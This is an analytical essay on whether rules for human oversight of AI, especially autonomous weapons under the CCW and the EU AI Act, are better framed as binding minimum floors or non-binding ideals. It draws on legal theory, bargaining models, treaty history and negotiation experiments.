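# Minimum Thresholds and Ideals in Negotiating Human Oversight of AI

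## What separates a floor standard from an aspiration standard?

A floor standard is a minimum requirement. A party that falls below it commits a breach, but any party may do more than it requires. An aspiration standard is an ideal or goal that parties should work towards, and falling short of it is not in itself a breach. Anyone who drafts a rule on human oversight of AI has to decide which kind of standard it sets. Human oversight is people's ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system, and their use of that ability. Diplomats in Geneva have argued since 2014 about how much of it to demand for autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator doing so. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to build human oversight into certain AI systems before selling them.

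If an armed force uses software to pick out targets, a floor standard for its oversight duty could read "no strike without a person's approval of the target", while an aspiration standard could read "states should strive for the fullest human control". The Geneva drafts have used wording close to a hybrid of the two, "appropriate human control is required".

A breach is easier to prove under a floor than under an aspiration. Suppose the software strikes a lorry that nobody had looked at. Under the floor, that single strike is a breach, and an investigator only has to establish that no one approved the target. Under the aspiration, the same strike proves very little, since the state may still have been striving to meet the standard. The hybrid uses the floor's mandatory verb, but the investigator must first settle what "appropriate" meant for that weapon on that day, and the state will have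 its own interpretation.

### Demanding, binding, precise

A drafter can decide separately how demanding a rule is, whether it is legally binding and how precisely to word it. Many rules still fit the common picture of a floor as low, binding and exact, and of an aspiration as lofty, voluntary and vague.

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), which describes how law-like an international commitment is along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds a state, so that others can judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts, have authority to interpret and apply the rule. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.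 The paper deliberately leaves out how demanding a rule is, because an explicitly non-binding declaration could have exactly the same content as a treaty.

A floor can therefore be high. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists a 1995 ban on the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which states adopted before anyone had used such a weapon. Giving up a whole class of weapon is a lot to ask, but the ban is still a floor because any use is a breach. A floor can also sit outside the law. States can promise each other a clear minimum in a political declaration. A state that then falls below it has broken its word, and the others can protest and apply political pressure but cannot bring a legal claim. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether legal force makes much difference in practice, though they take how carefully states word their agreements as a sign that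 states believe it does.

Binding treaties often contain aspirations. The articles of the International Monetary Fund oblige members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty calls on parties to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", wording so general that it is hard to say what would count as non-compliance. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is also binding, but most of its substantive commitments are exhortations. The Montreal Protocol added precise limits two years later. Conversely, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a fairly precise East-West agreement on security that its parties expressly kept non-binding. Drafters can also soften a floor with an escape clause. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

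A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one, as in an example that *The Concept of Legalization* borrows from the philosopher Fred Schauer. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed, the instruction "drive slowly" will slow them down, while a limit of 55 will not. Such exceptions matter less than the usual pattern, in which self-interested parties can interpret a general rule to suit themselves. Still, nobody can tell how demanding a rule is from its text alone, because that depends on what the parties would have done anyway. The depth of an agreement is how far it changes conduct from what it would have been without the agreement. Requiring a person to approve each target is a deep commitment for a military that plans to let drones choose their own targets, but a shallow one for a military whose officers already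 approve every strike.

Delegation matters most for the hybrid. The competition rules in the European Economic Community's founding treaty were mostly vague, as is the American Sherman Act's ban on "conspiracies in restraint of trade", but courts and agencies developed both into detailed bodies of law. Most international agreements have no such institutions behind them, so the states a vague rule is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. "Appropriate human control" could therefore become a real floor if a court applies it, but without a court, each defence ministry could continue to define it for itself.

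### Duty and aspiration

The distinction between the two kinds of standard is much older than the debate about AI. Lawyers still use the version that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out in *The Morality of Law* (1969), which separates a morality of duty from a morality of aspiration. The morality of duty starts at the bottom, with the rules without which an ordered society is impossible, while the morality of aspiration starts at the top, with excellence and the fullest use of human powers. Fuller took a comparison from Adam Smith, in which duties resemble the rules of grammar and aspirations resemble the advice critics give on writing elegantly. The two moralities lead to different verdicts on the same conduct. Faced with high-stakes gambling, a moralist of duty asks whether it does enough harm to forbid, while a moralist of aspiration asks whether it is worthy of a person's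 capacities and can judge it no more harshly than with disdain. Only the morality of duty bears directly on what the law should prohibit, because no law can compel people to be excellent.

Fuller also argued that we can judge what is bad without first knowing what is perfectly good, contrary to an objection going back to Plato that every duty depends on an agreed ideal. He appealed to ordinary experience. If a workmate asks for a hammer, or the nearest thing to it, I know not to pass a screwdriver or a length of rope, even if I don't know what the job is. If we measured everything from perfection, a five per cent shortfall would be easier to spot than a ninety per cent one, and it is not. On his account, this is also why societies surround punishments with formal procedure but award prizes rather informally. For human oversight, the argument suggests that states with quite different ideals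 of human control could still agree that some practices are unacceptable. It is persuasive for gross cases, such as a weapon that nobody can switch off, but helps less with cases nearer the line. Fuller himself called drawing that line one of the hardest tasks of social philosophy.

Fuller pictured a scale running from the most obvious demands of social life up to the highest aspirations, with an invisible pointer marking where duty ends. He wrote that a "great undeclared war" over where the pointer belongs dominates moral argument. Some people try to push it up, turning their own ideals into everyone's duties, and others pull it down. If the pointer is too high, duty stifles experiment and spontaneity. If it is too low, people are free to weigh their obligations against private ideals, like Fuller's poet who throws his wife into the river because he writes better without her. Much of the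 drafting of an oversight rule is a dispute over where to put the pointer. A delegation that wants to move "a person approves each target" from the operative articles into the preamble is pulling it down, whatever the delegation thinks of human control in general.

Fuller also tied duty to reciprocity. He argued that people accept a duty most readily when they created it by voluntary agreement, when what each side gives is in some sense equal in value, and when the party that owes the duty today may be owed it later. The duty lapses once it becomes perfectly clear that the other side does not intend to reciprocate. Treaties are voluntary by design. Equal value is harder to achieve in arms control, because a state with advanced autonomous weapons gives up much more under a ban on unapproved strikes than a state with none.

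The Dutch legal theorist Wibren van der Burg tried to make the scale more exact in *The Morality of Aspiration*. He argues that moral reasons higher on the scale are less obligatory, vaguer and more open to subjective interpretation, with a wide grey zone in the middle. He places the norm of giving money to the poor in this zone, since there are good reasons to give but no clear answer about how much or to whom. This seems to conflict with the legalization scheme of Abbott and colleagues, in which obligation and precision vary independently. The two accounts are compatible if van der Burg is describing how obligation and precision usually vary together in moral life, and Abbott and colleagues are describing the combinations available to drafters.

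A standard in the grey zone can also change character without anyone rewriting it. The Dutch act on medical treatment contracts combines strict rules for doctors with a general duty to provide "the care of a good caregiver". Van der Burg reads this phrase as an aspiration that no strict rule could capture. Late in the parliamentary debate, an amendment tied it to the professional standard, which in his view reduced it to a norm of duty. The same could happen to "appropriate human control" if someone ties "appropriate" to a published technical standard. In 1969, the trade lawyer John Jackson argued that the reverse can happen when a treaty mixes norms of obligation with norms of aspiration, because states may start to treat their strict obligations as mere aspirations too. He was warning of a risk, not reporting a finding, but the warning gives negotiators a reason to keep obligations and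 aspirations visibly separate in the text.

### The minimum core in human rights law

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, combines a floor standard with an aspiration standard. It covers rights such as food, health, housing and education. Article 2(1) requires each state to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", toward achieving those rights progressively. Abbott and colleagues count this among the treaty commitments that create at best weak legal obligations.

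The UN committee that monitors the Covenant had already taken a stronger view in *General comment No. 3* (1990). It accepted that no country can realise all these rights in a short time, and it called progressive realisation a necessary flexibility device. But the committee said states must still guarantee the rights without discrimination immediately, and must take deliberate, concrete and targeted steps within a reasonably short time after the treaty enters into force for them. A state that deliberately moves backwards must fully justify doing so, with reference to all the Covenant rights and to the resources it has.

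The committee also set a floor, a minimum core obligation to secure at least the minimum essential level of each right. If significant numbers of people in a country lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the state is on the face of it failing in its obligations. The state can still cite a lack of resources, but it must then show that it made every effort to use all the resources it has to meet those minimum obligations as a priority. Even a state that proves this must keep striving for the widest possible enjoyment of the rights and monitoring how far it falls short.

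A state can defend falling below this floor, but it bears the burden of proof. A similar core for human oversight might let a government argue that it had too few trained operators to supervise a system, provided it could show that it had tried to find them. States negotiated the aspiration in Article 2(1), which does not mention a minimum core. The committee, an expert body whose general comments do not themselves bind states, read one into it 24 years later. It inferred the core from more than a decade of examining states' reports, and argued that without one the Covenant would largely lose its reason for being.

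### The weapons convention and the AI Act

A person can oversee a system by approving its actions in advance or by supervising it as it acts. If approval is required, the system waits until someone says yes, so an inattentive operator causes delay. A supervised system acts on its own unless the person watching stops it, so an inattentive operator lets every action proceed. The rule "no strike without a person's approval of the target" requires advance approval, whereas "appropriate human control" may permit either. The expert group that handles the Geneva talks left the choice similarly open in 2019. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it concluded that people can exercise responsibility for autonomous weapons in various ways across the life of a system.

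Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention contains only general provisions, and the rules on particular weapons are in five protocols, which states accept individually. In July 2023, when the treaty had 126 parties, UNODA counted 119 parties to the protocol on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, 109 to the one on blinding lasers and 97 to the one on explosive remnants of war. Any party may propose a new protocol, but if one on autonomous weapons were adopted, it would bind only the states that accepted it.

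The CCW's parties created the expert group, formally the Group of Governmental Experts, in 2016. Its mandate for 2024 and 2025 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could negotiate the content of a rule and leave its legal status for later. The parties still have not decided that status. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument at the review conference of November 2026. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), they settled instead on a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

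Consensus in this setting means that no state formally objects, even if some disagree, as Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*. A state can let a text pass while recording its reservations or dissociating itself from particular paragraphs. It can also join the consensus on a treaty's text and never join the treaty. Supporters value the practice for the legitimacy it gives to decisions about national security, and in the CCW it has helped to bring in a wide range of states. Critics, notably Mexico, call it a de facto veto. It also lets governments hide their opposition, because when one delegation objects, others that share its view can stay silent and leave it looking isolated.

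In the CCW, the practice of deciding by consensus has a weak legal basis. Elvira Rosert's policy brief *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), published by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, traces it to the founding conference. The convention provides that states adopt new protocols in the same way as they adopted the convention itself, and in 1980 they adopted it without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. In 1995 the UN's legal office advised that a procedure that arose this way created no rule for the future and that the conference was free to choose another. Rosert recommends a two-thirds majority as a fallback. The parties have kept to consensus, so in practice one determined objector can stop a text.

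No single government could have vetoed the AI Act, because it needed only a majority in the European Parliament and a weighted majority among the member governments. The Act regulates AI systems as products that must meet requirements before they reach the market, much as the EU regulates lifts or medical devices. The strictest requirements short of an outright ban apply to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. The developer must assess whether such a system conforms to the requirements, including the Article 14 requirement that people can effectively oversee it. If the developer follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard written to support the law, the system is presumed to conform to the requirements the standard covers. National authorities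 can order a product off the market and fine the company, and courts have the final say on what the Act means. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

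## What does bargaining theory predict for each?

Political scientists and economists developed most of bargaining theory for treaties on pollution, trade and nuclear arms. It also applies to human oversight of AI, because there too each state would like the others to restrain themselves but would rather keep its own freedom. Negotiators therefore care about both participation, meaning how many states accept an agreement and which ones, and depth, meaning how much the agreement requires them to change. A demanding minimum threshold tends to deter states from joining. A state can sign an ideal and carry on as before, so an ideal seldom deters states but may have no depth.

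### An illustration with ten states

Suppose, as an illustration, that someone could score human oversight of weapons from 0, where nobody supervises the weapon, to 10, where a trained person with enough time and information approves every target. Ten states will accept binding standards up to 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Each limit is that state's reservation point, the worst deal it would still prefer to no agreement. Each state's current practice scores half its limit, for a total of 29.5. Assume that every member complies, and that a floor raises those below it exactly to the floor and leaves the others where they are.

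| Binding floor | States that accept it | Rise in total practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |

If all ten states must agree, the floor cannot be higher than 1. Nine already meet that floor, so the treaty only raises the most reluctant state's practice from 0.5 to 1. If the willing states can go ahead alone, the best whole-number floor is 7. It raises total practice by 14.5, which is 29 times the gain when all ten must agree, although half the states do not join.

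Suppose all ten states instead sign a non-binding ideal of 10, and each closes a share k of its gap from 10. The gaps add up to 70.5, so total practice rises by 70.5 times k. The ideal beats the consensus floor if k exceeds about 0.7 per cent, and it beats the floor of 7 if k exceeds about 21 per cent. Two diplomats who agree about every state's limits could therefore recommend different agreements if one thinks declarations close a tenth of the gap and the other thinks they close a quarter. Theory cannot determine k, so it has to be estimated from experiments and treaty data.

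### The least willing state

The consensus result follows what scholars call the law of the least ambitious programme. According to *The politics of international fisheries management* (Underdal, 1980), when a scheme needs the agreement of all the significant parties and they consider it only on its own merits, collective action will go no further than "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

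Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), list the argument's assumptions. Decisions need unanimity or consensus. States choose by weighing expected consequences and care only about their own gains and losses. If the talks fail, each state goes back to deciding for itself.

In a database of international environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus accounts for 47 per cent of the formal decision rules but 79 per cent of the rules that states use in practice. So the CCW is not unusual in keeping to consensus where the legal basis for it is weak. But changing the rule can change the result. In the late 1980s, European talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled under unanimity, and governments agreed on an ambitious standard once they could decide by majority.

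A reluctant state may also give way under unanimity. Underdal accepted that arguments, side payments and political pressure can change its position. When European governments negotiated a directive on large combustion plants in the 1980s, Britain wanted the weakest terms. The others compensated Britain's former coalition partners until Britain stood alone, and it then chose to concede. Underdal later added that only pivotal states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force after the United States had repudiated it. In the ten-state example, whether the state with a limit of 1 has a real veto depends on which state it is. If it has no autonomous weapons and no prospect of building any, the others lose little by leaving it out.

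Hovi and Sprinz also point out that the least enthusiastic party can block a rule before it is adopted, but if the rule then stays in force until everyone agrees to drop it, the most enthusiastic party can block its repeal. In 1990 any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have prevented the economic sanctions on Iraq, but none of them could later lift the sanctions alone. Even a low minimum for human oversight might therefore last. Raising it would be as hard as adopting it was, because the least willing state would have to consent again.

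The assumption that states care only about their own payoffs does not fit the CCW well. A protocol binds only its parties, so a purely self-interested state that disliked a high floor could let the text pass, stay out and benefit from its rivals' restraint. If it objects anyway, it probably expects the text to harm its interests even as an outsider, for example because its allies will treat the protocol as the normal standard. Similarly, a government that thought a declaration of ideals would affect no one would have little reason to fight over its wording, so hard bargaining over a non-binding text is some evidence that the participants expect k to be above zero.

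### Breadth against depth

Organisers who do not need consensus still have to choose how many states to leave out. In the example, lowering the floor from 8 to 7 reduces practice by one point in each of three member states but brings in two more states that each rise by 3.5, a net gain of four points. Lowering it again to 6 loses five points and brings in one state that rises by 3, a net loss of two.

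*Modesty May Pay!* (Finus and Maus, 2008) reports a similar effect in a harder setting. The ten states join any floor within their limits, whatever the others do. In the standard economic model of environmental treaties, by contrast, a country can free-ride by staying outside and enjoying the cleaner air that members' cuts produce. *Modesty Pays* (Finus, 2004), an earlier working paper, gives the mathematics for identical countries. Each gets a benefit B(x) from its own emissions x and suffers damage d from every unit that anyone emits. A country acting alone pollutes until the benefit of one more unit equals the harm to itself, so B′(x) = d. If n countries sign a treaty and maximise their joint welfare, each also counts the harm to its partners and stops at B′(x) = dn. Every new member therefore makes the obligation stricter for all members, and staying outside becomes more tempting. In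 a version with quadratic benefits, a treaty of three countries is stable and no fourth will join, even if there are a hundred countries.

Finus then lets the members count only a fraction α of the harm, so that B′(x) = αdn. With α at 0.65, the stable treaty has five members. If one unit is the amount each country would cut for purely selfish reasons, three ambitious members cut three units each, two more than they would have cut anyway, and the treaty adds six units in all. Five modest members cut 3.25 units each, and the treaty adds 11.25. Each of the five cuts slightly more because more countries benefit from every cut. Their target is modest only compared with what would be best for the five together, so the result does not support a floor as low as 1.

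Even if every country joins, a modest treaty still falls short of the best possible outcome. Finus thought it unlikely that countries starting from nothing would settle on a modest scheme that does worse than an ambitious one, but he could not rule it out in general. He also assumed that countries are identical, which real states are not.

Differences between states are central to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*. He argues that breadth and depth conflict only when all members must adopt the same policy. His example has five states, four of which would emit 1 unit each if left alone, while the fifth would emit 2. Without a treaty, total emissions are 6. One of the four then proposes a treaty that gives each state its own ceiling:

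| | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three similar states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 (outside) |
| Total emissions | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Including the reluctant fifth state makes the three similar states do more. They value its concession highly and will accept tighter ceilings in exchange. Relaxing their ceilings would not help to win it over, since it wants to keep its own emissions high and gains nothing from theirs. The example depends on Gilligan's strong assumption that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, which he acknowledges as a limitation. The fifth state would be better off outside a treaty among the other four, but this rule removes that option.

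A uniform floor is close to the case in which Gilligan expects a conflict. It does let keen states exceed the common standard, so a reluctant member lowers only what the others must do. But if keen states do much less than they would accept as binding, as in the ten-state example, lowering the obligation lowers their conduct too. If each of the ten states instead bound itself at its own limit, all ten would take part and total practice would rise by 29.5, about twice the gain from the floor of 7. The ideal would have to close 42 per cent of the gaps to do better.

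Tailored floors also have drawbacks. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier describe both uniform and tailored agreements as wasteful. Offering every state the same agreement ignores differences in the burden of compliance, while tailoring agreements multiplies the work of negotiating. Individual ceilings also suit emissions better than weapons. A government can explain to its parliament why it cut emissions more than a neighbour did, but it will find it harder to explain why its soldiers must approve each target when enemy soldiers don't have to.

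Depth also has more than one component. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) call the dilemma too simple for this reason, and count the specificity of a treaty's obligations among the features that matter. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* adds duration. Its model compares narrow, deep agreements that last with broad, shallow ones that do not, and also allows a small coalition to grow over time.

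### Compliance and enforcement

All ten states would comply with the consensus floor of 1, nine of them without changing their practice. If the ideal of 10 led each state to close a quarter of the gap between its practice and the ideal, total practice would rise by 17.6, but no state would reach the ideal. Counting the states that meet the standard would therefore favor the floor, even though the ideal would improve total practice more.

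Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), against a group of scholars they called the managerial school. Abram Chayes, Antonia Handler Chayes and others had observed that states mostly comply with treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They concluded that breaches usually come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity, and that help and transparency work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but makes as few mistakes as before may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

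Their model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. In the model, two states charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. Both would gain from mutual cuts, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, the victim has to suspend cooperation for two periods. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

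The paper's historical evidence mostly fits. The SALT II treaty required the superpowers to reduce their missile launchers and bombers but let their total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and several of its parties broke it. The Japanese battleship Yamato was 95 per cent heavier than Japan had announced. In world trade, governments strengthened the punishment for violations as they made the rules more demanding.

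The arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to explain, because they made real cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the old arms race is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaties. That is plausible, but it also shows how much any judgment of a treaty's depth depends on guessing what states would have done without it. They admit they cannot test the theory directly, since nobody can observe the treaties that states avoided.

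Expectations about enforcement also affect how states bargain. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which of several deals to adopt, and then each decides whether to keep it. When states care a lot about later years (a long "shadow of the future"), a deal is easier to keep because a state that cheats has more to lose.

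The condition for keeping a deal is fairly simple. Let z be a state's yearly gain from the deal, a its yearly gain while it cheats unnoticed, and c its yearly loss if cooperation collapses. Others take D years to notice the cheating and then retaliate forever, and the state discounts the future at a yearly rate r. Complying pays as long as

rD ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)].

Suppose a state gains 2 a year from cheating or 0.5 a year from the deal, and loses 1 a year if the deal collapses. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, it will comply as long as the others would catch it cheating within about seven years. Faster detection or a better deal makes compliance easier.

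A long future has the opposite effect on the bargaining. If a deal will last for decades, its exact terms are worth fighting over. Fearon treats this phase as a war of attrition, in which each side puts up with the cost of having no agreement and hopes that the other will concede. When neither concedes at once, the expected delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the difference between a state's better and worse deal, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' yearly costs without an agreement. In one of Fearon's examples the prize is 1, each side loses 5 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. The expected delay is then one year. If the discount rate falls to 5 per cent, the delay doubles.

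Bargaining is therefore likely to be harder over a floor that everyone thinks will last than over an ideal that nobody can enforce. A floor with an expiry date might be easier to agree on, since less depends on its terms. In talks among many states, a holdout has another reason to settle because the others may go ahead without it, unless the agreement cannot work without that state.

If states think nobody could detect violations, Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign vague agreements for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. American and Soviet arms talks in the 1950s were not serious, at least on the American side. Moscow refused on-site inspections because it suspected inspectors would spy. In 1963 the two sides agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from a distance, and reconnaissance satellites later made it possible to negotiate over missiles.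 Human oversight looks more like the problem of the 1950s, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo but cannot show whether an officer studied a target before approving it. Proving that might require a state to open its weapons software to a rival.

Fearon would predict vague wording like "appropriate human control" here, though states also have other reasons to be vague. His evidence is suggestive at best, since he calls it a preliminary assessment and discount rates are hard to measure. The link between a long future and long delays is clearest when only two deals are possible. If states can compromise between the two, bargaining theory gives no single answer.

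### Why states choose soft law

Political scientists call an agreement soft law when it is weak on obligation, precision or delegation, the three dimensions that Abbott and colleagues defined. An aspiration standard is nearly always weak on at least one of them, and a floor can be too.

Governments may choose soft law in good faith. It is quicker to negotiate, because less depends on each word. It leaves them more control over how to interpret and apply their promises, which matters most in areas close to national security. States with different starting points can sign the same text and move at their own pace. Soft law also helps when nobody knows how a technology will develop. A government that binds itself to "a person approves each target" may find in five years that the rule forbids a defensive system it badly needs, or that it permits something much worse than anyone imagined. A looser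 commitment lets the government adjust as it learns.

Soft commitments are less credible to other states than binding and precise ones because they are easier to explain away. But they sometimes matter more than negotiators expect. American negotiators, for example, underestimated the long-term significance of the non-binding Helsinki Final Act.

This account is more hopeful about ideals than Downs and colleagues' account of shallow treaties. Both can be true of the same text, since a declaration may attract some governments that want to learn and others that want to look responsible without changing what they do. The ten-state example does not show this mixture because every state in it has the same k. At the 21 per cent threshold, the state that refuses any binding standard above 1 would voluntarily practise about 2.5, which a sceptic will not believe. If no state goes beyond its own limit,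 states have to close 25 per cent of their remaining gaps for the ideal to match the floor of 7. If only the five keenest states respond to the ideal, they have to close about 49 per cent of theirs.

But the sceptic's correction may go too far. A state's limit describes what it would accept as binding, and the state may be willing to do more than it would promise. An army might have officers check every strike in peacetime and still refuse to commit to doing so in a major war.

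### Changing the assumptions

Adding up the ten scores assumes that a point of oversight is worth the same in any country. That is reasonable if each badly supervised strike does separate harm. It is wrong if the main danger is that one unsupervised weapon starts a war, because the harm then depends on the least restrained state. That state scores 0.5 today. The consensus floor doubles its score, while the floor of 7 leaves it unchanged. By this measure the consensus floor is the best binding option, although it looked almost worthless when the scores were added up. The ideal does better than the consensus floor only if k exceeds about 5 per cent. If no state will go beyond its limit, the ideal can at most match the consensus floor.

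The example also treats each state's limit as fixed, but restraint can put a state at a disadvantage unless its rivals join. Suppose the state with a limit of 8 will not accept any floor that its main rival, the state with a limit of 2, rejects. The floor of 7 then has four members and raises total practice by 11.5. If both states with a limit of 7 were counting on the state with a limit of 8, they leave too, and the remaining pair raise the total by only 4.5. A clause that brings the treaty into force only after enough states have ratified it offers some protection, because no state has to restrain itself before the others do. An ideal avoids this collapse, since no state's signature depends on another's. But concern about rivals may still reduce k, if each defence ministry waits to see what the others do.

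States also have reasons to hide their limits. If the most reluctant state claims it can accept only 0.5, its present practice, the consensus floor changes nothing. Among the willing states, the one with a limit of 8 might claim 6. The organisers would then count four states behind a floor of 7 and six behind a floor of 6, and the lower floor would look better. The total gain would fall from 14.5 to 12.5, and the state that misled them would have to raise its practice by 2 points instead of 3. An ideal removes most of the reason to understate a limit, but it lets a state overstate its intentions without penalty.

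A state can show that its limit really is low by holding out, but this can take a long time. In a version of Fearon's model where neither side knows how much the other loses from delay, the expected wait is roughly one divided by the discount rate, or about eleven years at 10 per cent. A state with an advanced weapons programme may lose very little from delay, and in the model the side that can wait longer gets the better deal.

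## What do negotiation experiments and treaty data show?

In the ten-state example, the choice between a binding floor and a non-binding ideal depended largely on k, the share of its gap from the ideal that a state closes voluntarily. Laboratory experiments can suggest how large k might be, because researchers can give people a goal that nobody enforces and measure how far they move toward it. Ratification records show whether real governments avoid treaties with precise obligations, which is a narrower question.

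### Negotiators who aim high

In three experiments reported in *Disconnecting Negotiated Outcomes and Evaluations*, Galinsky, Medvec and Mussweiler (2002) found that negotiators who focused on their target, meaning the ideal result they could obtain, got objectively better results but were less satisfied than those who focused on their lower bound, such as their reservation point. In the last experiment, the researchers reminded people of their lower bound after the bargaining, and those who had focused on their targets became more satisfied.

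The experiments were about what negotiators think of while they bargain, so they don't show whether the treaty should include an aspiration standard. A delegation can aim high while bargaining over a floor. Its target might be "a person approves every strike, with time to study it", and its reservation point "a person can always switch the weapon off". If diplomats behave like these negotiators, the delegation will get a stricter floor by keeping the target in mind.

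Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2019), in *Win-win in distributive negotiations*, used the same instructions with 444 MBA students, each of whom had to sell a flat. Each seller hoped for $520,000, had another buyer's offer of $380,000 to fall back on, and received a bid of $450,000. Sellers who focused on their target asked for an average of $534,880, compared with $510,092 for those who focused on their fallback, and sellers without instructions fell in between. The target group was less satisfied with the same bid, rating its satisfaction at 3.3 on a seven-point scale, while the fallback group rated its satisfaction at 4.7.

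A single question from the other side can have a similar effect. In a version with 201 professional salespeople, the buyer asked half of them how the bid compared with their fallback offer and the other half how it compared with their target. Those asked about their fallback would accept as little as £448,026 on average, while those asked about their target wanted at least £472,713.

Asking negotiators for their minimum can lead those with a strong alternative to demand more. Schaerer and colleagues asked 603 people online to sell a restaurant chain to a buyer who offered $7.5 million. Among sellers with a fallback of only $4.5 million, asking about their minimum price lowered the average counteroffer from $9.04 million to $8.58 million. Among those with a fallback of $9.5 million, it raised the average from $9.82 million to $10.34 million. If the chair of the Geneva talks asked every delegation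 for the least it could accept, delegations that badly need an agreement might ask for less, while a state with an advanced weapons programme, which can manage without an agreement, might hold out for more.

A weaker party can protect itself by setting a goal. *Using Self-regulation to Successfully Overcome the Negotiation Disadvantage of Low Power* studied 63 pairs of negotiators. Weaker negotiators without a goal finished an average of 8.2 points behind their opponents, while those with a goal finished about level.

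These findings are mostly about haggling over a price. The sellers in the flat and restaurant experiments answered one scripted bid with one number, so the experiments did not measure how often an ambitious seller ends up with no deal, which is the main risk of aiming high in treaty talks. Schaerer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which negotiators who pushed for better terms reduced the other side's motivation and productivity after the deal.

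### Pledges that others review

The closest laboratory equivalent of an aspiration standard comes from research on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own pledges and review one another's progress. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested this process using a public goods game, in which each player pays for something that benefits the whole group. The players were 195 students in Germany, in 39 groups of five.

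Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1. Every chip a student gave up paid each of the group's five members €0.05. If a group gave 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group gave all 100. Each member would earn €24 if everyone gave everything, and €14.50 if everyone acted only in their own interest.

The members first proposed group targets, and the median proposal became the target. Each member then pledged an amount. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. The members then gave their chips in two rounds, and everyone could see what the others had done. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale, either after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end.

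When grading came straight after the pledges or at the end, students proposed targets about 13 chips higher than students who did no grading. Higher targets led to higher pledges, and people who pledged more tended to give more, but grading had no direct effect on contributions. Groups that graded at the end gave 19 per cent more than groups without grading, which cut the average risk of the loss from 84 to 62 per cent. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in nine if grading made no difference. In all four versions, students on average pledged less than the target and gave less than they pledged.

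The students' grades depended on what they could see. When they graded before anyone had given anything, a high pledge earned a good grade. Between the two rounds, only the chips already given affected the grade. At the end, a student who had pledged more got a worse grade for the same contribution. Governments reviewing one another's human oversight would be closer to the first situation. They would mostly be grading pledges, because they could read each other's declarations but could seldom check the conduct behind them.

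The experiment also gives a rough estimate of k. Groups that set the maximum target of 100 chips gave 70 on average, and groups with lower targets gave 59. If the higher target caused the whole difference, it closed about 27 per cent of the gap between 59 and 100. That is above the 21 per cent at which the ideal starts to do better than the best floor in the ten-state example. But the groups chose their own targets, and more cooperative groups probably chose higher targets, so the true effect is likely to be smaller. Every group had a target, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without one.

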